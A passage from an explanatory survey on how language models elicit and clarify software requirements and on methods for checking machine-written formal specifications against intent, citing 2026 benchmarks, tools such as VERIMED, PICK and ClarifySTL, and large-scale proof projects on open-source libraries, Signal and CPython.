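Often the only way to recover a requirement that isn't in the text is to ask somebody. That takes several abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others. If a shop asks for software to "remove duplicates from the customer list", a model would need to:

- detect that the request is unclear
- locate the unclear part, in this case the word "duplicates"
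- ask about it instead of picking a reading
- elicit needs that the request doesn't hint at, such as a legal duty to keep a record of every deletion

### Detecting and locating ambiguity

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe Orchid, a benchmark that tests whether language models can detect and locate ambiguity in short programming tasks. They took 1,304 tasks from HumanEval and a similar collection, BigCodeBench, and had a language model rewrite each one four times, with a different kind of ambiguity each time. One rewritten task is to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list, which can be read in the two ways described earlier. Experts checked the rewritten versions of 328 tasks.

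The researchers then asked five models whether each requirement was ambiguous and, if so, why. Precision, the share of flagged requirements that really were ambiguous, was around 50%. The test contained equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requirements, so always answering "ambiguous" would also score 50%. Using the published precision and recall, we can calculate how often each model flagged the clear originals. These are the results for the HumanEval tasks, averaged over the four kinds of ambiguity:

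| Model | Flagged the ambiguous version | Flagged the clear original | Found the unclear part of the ambiguous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 87% | 82% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 63% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 64% | 51% |
| CodeLlama | 32% | 29% | 12% |

Yang and colleagues report a much lower rate for locating the unclear part, rarely above 23%. But that figure excludes answers that went on to suggest possible readings or a clarifying question. Those answers should also have located the unclear part, so the last column includes them. On the expert-checked BigCodeBench tasks, the four stronger models located it only 39% to 45% of the time.

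Claude 3.5 barely distinguished clear requirements from ambiguous ones, but it may have been right to flag some of the supposedly clear ones. The original HumanEval exercise on duplicates is ambiguous, and the CLEVER audit found gaps in many of the others. Some of the rewritten versions also aren't ambiguous in any ordinary sense. One original asked for the product of a number's odd digits, and its rewrite leaves out the requirement that the digits be odd. For 3526, the answers are 15 and 180. A reader of the rewrite has no reason to suspect that even digits don't count, so a model that calls it clear has read it correctly.

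False alarms matter more in real documents, where most requirements are clear. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (Nair and Anish, 2026) used two American transport specifications, one for road-weather monitoring and one for data from vehicles. Domain experts judged that readers with different background knowledge could interpret 76 of the 288 requirements differently. If GPT-4 had the same error rates here as on Orchid, it would flag about 57 of those 76 requirements and 136 of the 212 clear ones, so about seven in ten of the flags an engineer checked would be false alarms.

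Nair and Anish reduce false alarms by adding steps after the model's first guess. The model writes a question about each doubtful term, and the system checks whether the document already answers it. If not, the system looks for answers in three collections of Wikipedia articles, which stand in for readers with little, moderate and extensive knowledge. It flags the requirement if the answers differ. With GPT-4o-mini, precision and recall, each averaged over clear and ambiguous requirements, were between 0.73 and 0.76. These figures are rough because the test set contained only about 30 ambiguous requirements.

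The system still asked some pointless questions, such as what "cached" means in a requirement that users can get data as soon as it is cached. It also failed to flag a requirement to work out the severity of potholes from vehicle data, because the model found no ambiguous term in it, even though somebody would have to decide what makes a pothole severe.

The models in these two detection tests date from 2024 or earlier. Current models may be much better at telling clear requirements from ambiguous ones, but the tests of GPT-5.1 and later models described below don't measure false alarms.

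### Asking instead of guessing

A model that can recognise an ambiguity may still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, the newest from 2025, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When the researchers asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when the researchers just asked the questions themselves, the models nearly always answered them. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but at most about 5% of the time. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but they asked for clarification even less often.

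Su and Cardie suggest that training causes this gap. Developers train models to produce responses that human raters find helpful, and a direct answer usually looks more helpful than a clarifying question. A model could therefore learn to answer even when it can detect that the user's question has several meanings. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. A test would require comparing models trained with different rewards.

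The experiment also allows a simpler explanation, which is that the models answered because the prompt told them to. They may have "known" less than the title suggests, too. Most were noticeably worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so part of their success came from a tendency to say "ambiguous" whenever the prompt raised the possibility.

People often guess too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure in Minecraft. Sixteen times, it was unclear which object the instructor meant, as in "the red end" of a row that was red at both ends. The human builders never asked which one. Llama 3.3, the model that asked most often, asked a relevant question in five of these cases, but its prompt required it to ask if an instruction might be unclear.

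The builders were generally willing to ask questions. They asked 182 clarifying questions, typically about details that would change the result, such as "what color blocks?" They also asked 218 questions to confirm something, often building first and then asking "like that?" Many of the ambiguities they ignored were harmless, such as what "that" referred to when an instructor said "that is great".

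Guessing is sensible in Minecraft because a misplaced block takes seconds to move. One builder misunderstood "the previous one", got a correction, and carried on. A wrong guess in a spacecraft's specification may go unnoticed until the landing, so a model that writes specifications should ask more often than these builders did. But it should ask only when different answers would lead to different systems, or engineers will stop reading its questions.

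### Language models as interviewers

An interviewer also has to choose the topics. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) had GPT-4o conduct 33 interviews with students playing the client of a software project for a hair salon or a ski resort. In 16 interviews, the model had a three-sentence prompt telling it to "bombard the stakeholder with questions", one or two at a time. In the other 17, it had a long prompt with detailed interview guidelines.

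Students rated the interviews for mistakes that human interviewers commonly make, such as leaving out questions or wording them vaguely. The model did about as well as students who had conducted 18 earlier interviews after training on such mistakes. It did more than the students to rank features by importance and to summarise at the end. Trained students are a modest standard, though, and the study didn't compare the model with professional analysts.

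With the short prompt, the model elicited 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly. The study gives no corresponding figure for human interviewers. The students had just read a description of their scenario, and the researchers had taken the requirements from the same scenarios. The model therefore had to get people to repeat what they had just read, which is easier than uncovering what an art historian thinks is too obvious to mention.

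Some of the model's behaviour would be risky in a real project. When a student didn't know how customers should make a booking and asked for help, the model proposed a complete sequence of steps. A client who accepts such a proposal may adopt the model's idea without having thought about what she needs. When students seemed short of time or interest, the model sometimes ended the interview without asking who else it should consult. Asking might have led it to someone like the bank lender in Walia and Carver's example.

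*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) compared individual follow-up questions written by GPT-4o with those interviewers had asked. GPT-4o wrote a question at each of 20 points in transcripts of people explaining how they choose flats, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics, based on what the speakers had just said. Online raters scored the model's questions slightly higher than the interviewers' for relevance, clarity and informativeness, but the differences weren't significant.

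In another experiment, GPT-4o and an analyst with three years' experience each wrote questions designed to avoid a particular mistake, such as failing to ask about an unclear statement. Raters thought GPT-4o's question avoided the mistake better in 87 of 128 pairs.

But nobody asked the people in the transcripts the model's questions, so the ratings measure how good a question looks to a stranger, which can differ from how much it reveals. The researchers' list of mistakes includes asking a technical question, yet a technical question about file formats led the art historian to explain that there was no digital archive.

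### Needs that nobody has mentioned

*From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 101 short requests for websites. Annotators had listed needs that each request left out, about how the site should work, what it should contain and how it should look. A language model played the user and revealed these needs only in reply to relevant questions.

| Interviewer | All unstated needs elicited | Needs about appearance elicited |
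|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with a plain prompt | 13% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reason before each question | 8% | under 1% |
| LLMREI's short prompt | 39% | 9% |
| Prompt based on interviewers' common mistakes | 52% | 17% |
| OntoAgent, the researchers' own system | 69% | 55% |

OntoAgent first builds a checklist from descriptions of other websites, arranged as a tree. One branch might run from "interaction" to "search" to "sorting rules". It then ranks the items by their relevance to the request and asks the user about the top one. After each reply it reranks the remaining items, and it drops a whole branch if the user rules it out, for example by saying that the site needs no login. Adding the checklist to GPT-5.1 raised its score from 13% to 41%, and the other steps accounted for the rest of the gain. With six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, OntoAgent scored between 55% and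 68%.

A lack of knowledge can't be the main reason for the 13% score. LLMREI's prompt contains no information about websites, yet three sentences instructing the model to keep asking tripled the score, apparently with the same model. As with the trivia questions, the models could do more than they did by default.

The checklist helps most when a new project resembles earlier ones. It came from a separate part of the same collection of website tasks as the test. A similar checklist for spacecraft would include a question about false sensor signals only if someone had recorded the problem on an earlier project. The hazard analysis for the dressing robot depended less on precedent, because its analysts asked systematically how each action could go wrong. A model could ask those questions too, but Jin and colleagues didn't try this.

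The simulated user also makes elicitation easier than it is with people. It can reveal only needs that the annotators had listed, according to *ReqElicitGym* (2026), which describes the test environment. Its needs are therefore fixed from the start, unlike those of the physician who realised halfway through an interview that his main objective was something else. A model would also get no credit for raising an important need that wasn't on the list. Jin and colleagues also had six students play clients and rate the interviewers. The students gave OntoAgent 5.9 out of 7 for effectiveness and the next best system 5.1.

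### Newer models on real commissions

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newest models on larger projects. The researchers adapted 100 freelance software jobs from Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The model received an incomplete request and some files, questioned a simulated client, and then had to build the software without further contact. In a separate run that started from the same conversation, it answered questions about what the client wanted. The researchers based these 512 questions on recorded conversations between the real clients and freelancers.

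| Model | Score for understanding the requirements | Projects that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.5% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.0% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.3% | 60% |

These scores are much higher than the 13% for GPT-5.1, but the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. Li and colleagues told the models to clarify important details, and a supervising model checked that each of the client's replies was accurate and complete, which doesn't happen with real clients. The understanding score also counts correct guesses, so it doesn't show how much the models learned by asking. GPT-6 Astra may have had a small advantage, since the researchers used it to identify the requirements in the original conversations.

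Even with this help, the best model failed a third of the projects. Some failures must have come from programming mistakes, but models that understood the requirements better tended to pass more projects.

Asking questions only at the start isn't enough. In the original conversations where requirements emerged after the initial request, on average 69% of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. The other 31% came up later, when a model working under SWE-Clar's rules might already be writing code and unable to ask anyone.

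Coding agents also miss some kinds of information more than others. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) measures how much of the necessary information agents identify before writing code to change existing software. Three agents, each tested with six models, did best at identifying the purpose and scope of the change. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, identified only 42% of the information about what the data mean and which conditions they must always satisfy. The limit on Ariane 5's horizontal bias is an example of such a condition.

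None of these studies had a model interview real stakeholders of a safety-critical system. The interviewees were students or simulated users. The transport specifications came from real projects, but the researchers interviewed nobody about them. Shen and colleagues warn that their interviews didn't cover subjects such as medical devices or autonomous driving.

Korn and colleagues expect language-model interviewers to be most useful when a project has many stakeholders, because each extra interview costs very little. Interviewing more people could help a safety-critical project even if the model's questions were no better than a student's. The engineer responsible for Mars Polar Lander's leg sensors missed the review of the touchdown code. A model could have asked that engineer separately what might cause a false signal, but only if someone had put the engineer on the list of people to interview.

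## Methods for checking machine-written specifications against intent

Even after a language model has interviewed the right people, it can write a formula that doesn't match what they told it. People often miss such mistakes when they read formulas, so researchers have looked for checks that need less reading. Some compare several of a model's answers with one another, without involving a user. Others present the user with particular cases or with questions about unclear wording.

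### Comparing several translations

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, describe VERIMED, a tool for checking medical-device requirements. They tested it on 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which pumps a patient's blood past a filter with a cleaning fluid, the dialysate, on the other side. The check for ambiguity works like this:

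1. A language model translates the same requirement into logic five times, with a setting that encourages variety.
2. For each pair of formulas, a solver looks for a situation that one allows and the other forbids.
3. If the solver finds one, the tool flags the requirement as ambiguous and gives the situation to the model, which rewrites the English.
4. The process repeats until all five formulas mean the same thing, and the user can then review the new wording.

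One requirement is that the dialysate temperature must be "within 33 to 40°C". The model's formulas differ on whether the two end points count. With T for the temperature, they allow the following:

```
Formula           33°C    36°C    40°C
33 < T < 40       no      yes     no
33 ≤ T ≤ 40       yes     yes     yes
33 < T ≤ 40       no      yes     yes
```

The solver finds the disputed values, 33 and 40, and the model adds the word "inclusive" to the requirement. Including 33 is probably right, because another requirement has the machine raise an alarm when the temperature falls below 33°C. But the model also changes "temperature parameter" to "temperature setting". If the original meant the fluid's actual temperature, the new wording no longer covers a faulty heater that makes the fluid hotter than the setting.

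VERIMED flagged 12 of the 64 requirements before rewriting and none afterward. But the model proposed every rewrite, so this result shows only that it now interprets its own wording consistently. A stakeholder still needs to check whether the wording matches what people wanted.

After another rewrite, all five formulas agreed, but the rewrite had dropped part of the requirement. The original said that a pump should deliver a drug against blood clots "at the set rate or set volume". The rewrite requires "exactly the set rate" and doesn't mention volume, the other way of dosing.

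The figure of 12 is also somewhat uncertain. Hall and Eiers list 14 different formulas for the drug requirement and six for each of two others. Five translations can't produce that many if each counts as one formula. The tool may have counted separate statements within one translation as rival formulas. If so, it could have flagged some requirements just because they demand two things, such as bypassing the filter and sounding an alarm.

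The solver also checks for requirements that the others make redundant, and it found two. One requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the patient's return line falls below a limit. Under another, the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. If that is a fact about the world, the alarm could never sound, but if it is a rule for setting the limit, the pressure could still drop later and the alarm is necessary. An engineer has to decide which was meant, the indicative or the optative statement, a distinction introduced at the start of the chain.

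A consistency check alone catches much less. Hall and Eiers planted one fault at a time in the 64 requirements, and the requirements remained consistent in every case. One fault reversed the requirement that the machine disconnect and sound an alarm when the dialysate was too cold. The tool detected 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each faulty requirement with the original, which a real project wouldn't have.

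### What five samples miss

A requirement can be ambiguous even if a model translates it the same way every time. Suppose it has two readings and the model picks one 95% of the time. The probability that five independent translations all use that reading is 0.95^5, or about 0.77, so the check would miss the ambiguity roughly three times in four.

| How often the model picks its preferred reading | Chance that 5 translations all agree | Chance that 30 translations all agree |
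|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% |

If a model chooses one of two readings 95% of the time, it takes 59 translations to have a 95% chance of seeing both. A more predictable model requires even more. If it always interprets "remove duplicates" as keeping one copy, no number of translations will reveal that some users want to drop every repeated number. The model's preference comes from its training and may have little to do with what a particular user wants.

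Sampling more specifications brings out more meanings. Dai and colleagues drew 50 formal specifications for each HumanEval task, and their measure of variety was still rising slowly, by about 12% between the 30th and 50th samples. Some of that variety comes from mistakes, so someone has to separate real alternative readings from bad translations.

### Translating the formula back into English

In a round-trip check, a model translates a formula into English and then back into a second formula, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. All 64 haemodialysis requirements passed this test. Hall and Eiers also tried it on 144 requirements for a pump that lets patients control their own pain relief. Of these, 135 passed at first and the other nine after one round of repairs.

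The check starts from the formula, so it can miss many errors that are already there. Suppose the hospital wants the allowed range to include 40°C, but the model writes "33 < T < 40". The English version will say that the temperature must be above 33 and below 40, and a model will easily turn that back into the same formula, so the check passes despite the error. If the check fails, the original formula may still be correct, because the mistake may have been made in translating the English back into a formula.

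A person can check a formula without reading logic by comparing an English translation of it with what she wanted, but she has to trust the translation. In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had two annotators compare formulas with English descriptions that models had written from them. GPT-4o's descriptions kept the formula's meaning 95% of the time, and those of a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, did so 91% of the time. Even with the better model, about one description in twenty could lead a reader to approve a requirement the formula doesn't express. The English can also reintroduce an ambiguity, since "between 33 and 40" naturally describes all three temperature formulas.

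### Mistakes that several answers share

Another approach is to generate many formulas and accept the most common meaning. Dai and colleagues show how this can fail on the task described earlier, finding the last drop in a list of numbers. In 30 attempts, a model wrote the correct specification five times and the one that always accepts −1 eight times, so the most common meaning was wrong. If those proportions are typical of the model, taking more samples would only make it more likely that the wrong specification is chosen.

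Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, some hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. Programs failed on the same test cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

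Ariane 5's two units failed together because they ran the same program. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that two separately written programs wouldn't have been fully independent either. There is even less reason to treat repeated answers from one language model as independent, and Dai and colleagues point out that different models also tend to share mistakes. Knight and Leveson's programmers all worked from one specification, so a requirement missing from it would have been missing from all 27 programs.

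Dai and colleagues try to make shared mistakes less likely by having the model express the same task in two languages with different structures. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten specifications in ordinary logic.
2. A program cuts these into pieces and uses the pieces as the vocabulary of two new languages. Each of the ten specifications must have a different structure in the two languages.
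3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver compares them, and the method accepts a specification only if one from the other language means the same thing.

For example, one language might express the formula "if p, then q" in two words, one for "if p, then ..." and one for "q". The other might use three, for "if ..., then ...", "p" and "q". The model therefore can't simply repeat the structure of its first answer when it writes the second.

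The researchers tested two small models, running one of them with and without extended reasoning. They used HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted every right output in their tests and rejected the wrong outputs of every buggy program. The table shows results averaged over the three model settings.

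| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct, HumanEval+ | Same, LiveCodeBench | Tasks with an accepted specification, HumanEval+ | Same, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 32% | 19% | | |
| Round trip through English | 49% | 28% | 65% | 52% |
| Most common meaning | 52% | 43% | 73% | 49% |
| Two languages | 60% | 57% | 30% | 9% |

The two-language method was the most reliable on average, but it left most tasks without a specification. This was partly justified, because only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks had a correct specification among the model's first attempts. The other two methods must therefore have accepted wrong specifications for many tasks. For a safety-critical system, an unresolved requirement is better than a wrong formula that everybody believes. Still, about four in ten of the specifications that passed the best check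 were wrong. Stronger models would presumably do better, given their results on CLEVER.

Using two languages reduced shared mistakes but did not eliminate them. When two HumanEval+ specifications were both wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25% of the time if they came from the same language and 22% of the time if they came from different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10% to 6%. Specifications in both languages use pieces of the same ten specifications, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, all ten had been wrong.

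Using two languages can also expose an ambiguity that ordinary sampling tends to hide. One HumanEval task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word, but doesn't say what to do if the word being searched for is empty. In ordinary logic, 13 of the model's 22 valid specifications required the answer "true", and only two followed the main alternative reading, which requires "false". In one of the new languages, all ten required "true", while in the other, eight of ten required "false". Because the specifications within each new language mostly agreed, the ambiguity became clear only when the two languages were compared, which produced a question for the user.

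### Showing the user test cases

TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research, presents such questions to the user as tests. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests, and the tool looks for tests on which the programs give different results. The user marks each test as right, wrong or undefined, and the tool discards programs that fail the approved tests.

Lahiri gives an example with the request to find the elements that two lists share:

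| Inputs | Proposed output | User's answer |
|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | [2,3] | Yes |
| [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] | [2,2] | No |

The second answer shows that the user wants each shared number only once, a detail missing from the request. "Undefined" is also a useful answer. If nobody cares what a program does with a certain input, a specification that requires one particular result for it is too strict.

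*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a user study that measured how accurately Python developers judged AI-written code, how long they took and how much mental effort they needed. According to Lahiri, the 15 professional developers judged the code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also reported significantly less mental effort with TiCoder.

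This is a large improvement, even for a small study. But the tasks came from programming benchmarks, so the developers were checking code against somebody else's description. They also judged programs rather than logical formulas, and a handful of approved tests doesn't show how the code behaves on other inputs. The approved tests remain useful after the session because a programmer can rerun them whenever the code changes.

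### Choosing between formulas by example

Prasad and colleagues apply a similar idea to formulas in a tool called PICK. It starts with several candidates, usually about four, and shows the user two examples at a time that distinguish them. The user accepts or rejects each example, or says she is unsure. Each decision counts for or against every candidate. PICK eliminates a candidate after two votes against it, so that a single mistake by the user is not enough to remove one. In early trials, when one vote was enough, many participants eliminated every candidate.

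Take the requirement that a red light is on exactly once. Two of the candidates in their study amount to the following:

```
A:  red is off until (red is on, and from the next step always off)
B:  eventually (red is on, and from the next step always off)

Sequence                        A allows it?    B allows it?
off, on, then off for ever      yes             yes
on, off, on, then off for ever  no              yes
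```

B is one of the misreadings described earlier. Someone who has never seen temporal logic can tell that red comes on twice in the second sequence. If she rejects that sequence, her answer counts against B.

For each kind of task, 50 people judged examples without seeing the candidates. The table compares them with the 50 people described earlier, who chose directly from a list.

| Task | Right answer from reading candidates | Right answer from judging examples |
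|---|---|---|
| Pattern for words made of the letters a and b | 22% | 72% |
| Pattern for times of day | 62% | 84% |
| Pattern for calendar dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 66% |
| Pattern for variable names | 50% | 58% |
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 70% |
| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 66% |
| Access to computer equipment | 46% | 64% |

The people who judged examples did better on every task, and four of the seven differences were statistically significant. On the date task, where all four candidate patterns were wrong, two thirds of the people who judged examples eliminated all four. This result matters most here, because a model may not produce any correct candidate. On the access policies, they were also more likely than the readers to eliminate every candidate, even though one was right. Rejecting a correct policy wastes time, but it is safer than approving one that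 lets the wrong person in.

Novices using PICK found the right temporal logic formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in temporal logic got the same requirements right 43% and 44% of the time. The trained people had to write the formulas themselves, whereas PICK's candidates always included a correct one, so these results don't show that novices with a tool understand logic better.

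Because people sometimes misjudge examples, Barnaby and colleagues propose asking them multiple-choice questions about how a program should behave in general. Prasad and colleagues also found that checking with examples depends on the examples being small and self-contained. They left out database queries because a user can't tell whether a query's result is right without checking it against the whole database. They also didn't test badly worded descriptions, which are common in real requirements documents.

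### Asking about the wording

ClarifySTL asks the user about the requirement itself before the model writes a final formula. It looks first for missing times, numbers and logical conditions, then for words with more than one reading. To phrase a question about an ambiguous word, a model writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and lists the differences. With GPT-4o, human judges thought 95% of these questions identified the real problem, compared with 67% when the model compared the formulas directly. Translating back into English is therefore useful for finding questions, even though it is a weak test of correctness.

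The worked example from Fang and colleagues starts with this requirement: if signal x1 exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, signal x2 will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The tool asks how much x2 should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user says that they begin the first time x1 exceeds 0.2. The final formula amounts to this:

```
If x1 exceeds 0.2 at some time between 10 and 150 seconds,
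then x2 stays below 0.5 from 0 to 30 seconds
```

The formula doesn't match the user's answers. Suppose x1 first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds. The user wants x2 restricted from 100 to 130 seconds, but the formula restricts it from 0 to 30 seconds. The formula also replaces a decrease of 0.5 with a level below 0.5. Both questions were sensible, but the translation went wrong after the user had answered them. Showing the user an example in which x1 first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds could have revealed the error.

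In the tests, ClarifySTL's formulas agreed with the reference formulas on 83% and 85% of sampled signals in two collections, compared with 70% and 74% for the best earlier tool. The test sentences came from research collections, and Fang and colleagues trained the detectors on versions that a language model had deliberately made unclear. Real documents may be unclear in other ways. The process took an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement, so a document with hundreds of requirements would need a large number of rounds.

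Ten graduate students and researchers experienced in this logic answered the questions. They hadn't written the requirements, so they had to choose plausible answers. When two participants clarified the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched 87% of the time.

### Which failures the methods can detect

The methods overlap most on ambiguity and translation errors. They do much less for false domain assumptions and missing requirements.

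| Method | Ambiguity | Translation error | False domain assumption | Missing requirement | Helps a reviewer notice mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several translations (VERIMED) | If the translations differ | If the translations differ | Only if it clashes with another statement | Only if a translation happens to add it | Yes, by giving the disputed case |
| Round trip through English | No | Rarely, unless a person reads the English | No | Only if a reader thinks of it | Yes, if the English is accurate |
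| Two languages | If the languages favour different readings | Often | No | No | Yes, if somebody compares the rejected answers |
| Test cases (TiCoder) | If the candidate programs differ | If a test exposes it | Only if a test reminds the user | Only if a test reminds the user | Yes, in a small study |
| Choice by example (PICK) | If the candidate formulas differ | If an example exposes it | Only if an example reminds the user | Only if an example reminds the user | Yes, on several tasks |
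| Questions (ClarifySTL) | Yes, if it detects the unclear words | No, if the error comes after the questions | Only if a question reminds the user | Missing details, such as a time limit | Only before the final translation |

No method searches systematically for requirements that nobody has thought of. The closest any comes is when a model adds a condition without being asked. When VERIMED rewrote the requirement about the anti-clotting drug, it added that the pump delivers the drug only while the patient is connected. A clinician reading the rewrite might realise that she had always assumed this, or that it is wrong in some situation. But the model can add only conditions that its training makes likely, and the clinician still has to notice them.

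Concrete examples can also jog people's memories. Prasad and colleagues let users edit the examples, because seeing one sometimes makes them think of a more interesting one. None of these studies measured how often that leads someone to a new requirement.

Whether PICK would have caught the Mars Polar Lander error would have depended largely on luck. If engineers had used it on the flight software specification, every candidate formula would probably have lacked the rule about ignoring early sensor signals. The candidates would then have agreed about a leg that signals touchdown at 1,500 metres, so PICK would have had no disagreement about that case to show the engineers. PICK can also generate examples from a single remaining formula, and one of them might have shown the false signal followed by an engine shutdown at 40 metres. Any engineer would have rejected that example at once, but nothing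 in the method makes it likely to appear.

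## Machine-written specifications in real projects

Researchers tested PICK and TiCoder on small tasks. In autumn 2026, several companies published proofs about software that people already use. Language models wrote nearly all of these proofs, but the specifications came from various sources.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the start-up Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. All were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests open-source software by running it on large numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. To fuzz-test a library, someone first has to write an entry point, a short program that passes each input to the library.

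Anthropic and Theorem turned these existing tests into specifications. For each entry point, the property amounts to this:

```
for every input under 64 MB:
    the compiled program exits normally, with no crash,
    no memory-safety error and no failed assertion
```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work covered 239 entry points and took a few weeks. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, and Rocq's kernel, which checks each step, accepted them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their length at about 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, gives a billion. Nobody will read that much proof, so people have to trust the kernel and the specifications.

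Claude found bugs when some properties turned out to be false. OpenNET reports that Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

Keles explains that proving things about compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler and requires only one description of the machine, instead of a separate description of every programming language. Such a proof can also cover supporting code that a source-level proof leaves out. A blogger at kirancodes.me fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs use while they run.

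But the proofs depend on domain assumptions about the machine and about Linux. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget on a RISC-V processor, and they don't cover faulty hardware or code that the program loads while running. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is much more widely used than RISC-V and harder to model. The security company Zellic published a similar proof for an x86 program eight days after Anthropic's announcement.

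### Properties that almost everyone wants

Nobody had to interview stakeholders to write these specifications, because hardly anyone wants a library to overwrite memory it shouldn't touch, and engineers broadly agree on what that means. The same formula also works for many libraries, so people can put far more effort into checking it than into one they use only once.

Never crashing is a very weak property, however. A sorting program that always returns an empty list never crashes. Mars Polar Lander's software could shut down the engines too early without crashing, so a proof that it couldn't crash would not have exposed the fault. Ariane 5 is a better case for general properties, because its fault was a failed number conversion.

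A general property such as "exits normally" can also be too strict. Some programs deliberately stop when they detect corrupted data because continuing would be more dangerous, and the property could forbid this.

Developers can add some of the missing intent by writing assertions, and the proof covers only as much of it as they write down. For example, a fuzz test for a compression library might assert that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, and the proof would then cover that property too.

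Bugs that break a program's own rules are harder to specify because somebody has to know the rule first. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer rules that packages such as NumPy and Pandas ought to satisfy and then test them on generated inputs. An inferred rule can sound sensible and still not be what the developers wanted, and the researchers validated the bugs extensively by hand before reporting them. Developers have since patched several.

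### Standards, experts and existing code

A public standard is another way to avoid guessing. Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format. The people who wrote and revised it had already decided much of what the code should do.

Security protocols need more expert judgement. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google team verified the reference implementation of Signal, the messaging protocol. A human-guided agent wrote the specifications in Lean, and other agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. One property was forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Another was post-compromise security, which means the conversation can become secure again after keys are stolen.

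Signal's proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is still far more text than the short rules that people misjudged in the capture-the-flag experiment. Engineers can't test a definition of secrecy the way they can test the processor description against real chips.

Some programs have no specification except their own code. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 agents translated functions line by line into Lean from the source of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, covering 16% of CPython.

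One of these functions counts the numbers in a range. For example, the range from 1 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3 contains 1, 4 and 7, so the function returns 3. The original code asserts that the step is never zero, and every proof about the copy assumes the same. The proofs therefore wouldn't reveal whether another part of CPython could pass the function a step of zero.

The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt memory. Almost anyone would call those faults bugs. The other reports are harder to judge because, as Andrews and Zhang point out, "Python" in practice means whatever CPython does. Someone who calls CPython's behaviour wrong must have some other idea of what Python should do, and CPython's developers may not share it.

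In an Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of CPython's behaviour. The interpreter agreed with CPython on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. According to OpenNET, the roughly 850 programs on which they differed were all known edge cases. The proof alone couldn't have revealed these differences because it compared the interpreter with the formal account, not with CPython.

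### Sixteen fixes to an agent toolkit

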